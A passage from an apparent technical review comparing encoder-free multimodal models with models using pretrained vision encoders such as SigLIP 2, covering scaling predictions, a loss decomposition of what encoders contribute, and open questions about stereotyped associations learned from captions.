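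Editing the training images had mixed effects. Brinkmann and colleagues used an image generator to change the apparent gender of people in about 159,000 ImageNet pictures, then trained three models further on the edited images. The gender bias score fell from 0.65 to 0.45 for BEiT, hardly changed for MoCo (1.41 to 1.39) and rose from 0.59 to 0.64 for MAE.

None of this shows whether captions make stereotypes worse. Liu and colleagues trained CLIP and DINO on the same 10 million images, which would be a good way to test that, but they compared the encoders' abilities rather than their social biases.

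### What pretrained weights supply

Three studies from late 2026 compared encoder-free models with models that have an encoder, and their results seem to conflict on how much a pretrained encoder helps.

*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* trained language models of 11 sizes with and without a SigLIP 2 encoder. The encoder-free models had a higher loss on image-text data at every compute budget tested, and at the largest budget they needed about 1.6 times as much compute to reach the same loss. But their loss fell faster as compute increased, and the paper predicts that they will catch up at about $6\times10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. It estimates that Kimi K2.5's pretraining took more than a thousand times that number. The encoder-free models are predicted to catch up first on scientific and technical questions, and much later on screenshots, text in images and captions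 of photographs.

*What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* examined what the encoder contributes. It measured how well a model predicts the same text with the real image, with the image's patches shuffled, and with a plain grey image. If the losses are $L_{\text{real}}$, $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ and $L_{\text{grey}}$, the value of the image splits into two parts:

$$L_{\text{grey}}-L_{\text{real}}=(L_{\text{grey}}-L_{\text{shuffled}})+(L_{\text{shuffled}}-L_{\text{real}}).$$

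The first part comes from features that shuffling preserves, such as colours and textures. The second comes from layout, including the order of letters in a word.

With a small language model, almost all of the encoder's advantage came from layout. On document images, layout lowered the loss by 0.70 with a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder and by 0.06 without one. With shuffled images, the models with and without the encoder had nearly the same loss on five of six image types. When the answer contained digits from a document, the image raised accuracy on those digits from 62% to 90% for the model with the encoder, but by only two or three points for the models without one.

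The encoder's architecture alone didn't produce this advantage. A copy of SigLIP 2 with random weights didn't help during 8 billion tokens of training. But large public encoder-free models, including Gemma 4 12B, scored 0.53 to 0.76 on layout for the same documents, close to the 0.65 to 0.82 of recent encoder-based models. A model can therefore learn layout without a pretrained encoder, given enough of the right training.

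*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* trained its models for much longer, using compute equivalent to up to 1.1 trillion text tokens, and included the compute used to pretrain the encoder. An encoder that started from random weights did as well as a pretrained one. When the researchers left pretraining compute out of the count, more pretraining still improved ImageNet accuracy but not the finished model's answers. Pretrained weights seem to give a model an early advantage that longer training can erase.

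Models with no encoder still did worse on visual questions than models with one. The gap was largest for text and charts, and adding 0.4 billion parameters to the language model, as many as the encoder had, didn't close it. Giving the language model's early layers extra parameters used only for images worked about as well as a separate encoder, so parameters dedicated to vision helped whether they were in an encoder or in the language model.

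The largest budget in this study was about $3\times10^{22}$ operations, well past the predicted catch-up point, and the encoder-free models were still behind. This doesn't refute the prediction, because the studies used different architectures and measured different things. An average loss over all image-text data can hide a weakness in reading, because much of the loss depends on predicting ordinary language.

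### Why text still shapes what these models see

In all three studies, the training loss counts only text tokens, so an image token affects it only if a text token draws on it through attention. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* found signs of this dependence in a model with 8 billion parameters. Its loss on image-text data fell slowly at first and then dropped sharply. During the sharp drop, the share of one layer's attention going to image tokens rose from 0.22 to 0.65. The paper suggests that the text tokens did not draw on the image tokens until these were informative enough.

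The value of a visual detail therefore depends on the text. If $z$ is a detail of the image, $r$ is everything else the model can use and $t$ is the text, then knowing $z$ can lower the average loss by at most the conditional mutual information

$$I(t;z\mid r)=H(t\mid r)-H(t\mid r,z),$$

where $H$ is entropy, here the uncertainty that remains about the text. In the ironing photograph, $z$ could be the hand that holds the iron. If the text never mentions the hand or anything related to it, this quantity is zero, and training doesn't reward the model for representing it. A question such as "Which hand is he using?" makes it positive. Question-and-answer data can thus teach distinctions that captions leave out, with or without an encoder.

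Predicting text can also teach a model the stereotypes that contrastive training picks up from captions. Even without CLIP's vectors, a model can lower its loss by giving "nurse" a higher probability when an image shows a woman and no uniform is visible. The three studies compared loss and accuracy, not social bias, so it is still unknown whether encoder-free models have weaker stereotyped associations than models with caption-trained encoders.

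Another model's encoder can also influence training through captions. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, the multimodal training used captions that Qwen2.5-VL-32B had written for web images, so even the models with no encoder learned from descriptions that depended on what Qwen's encoder had preserved.
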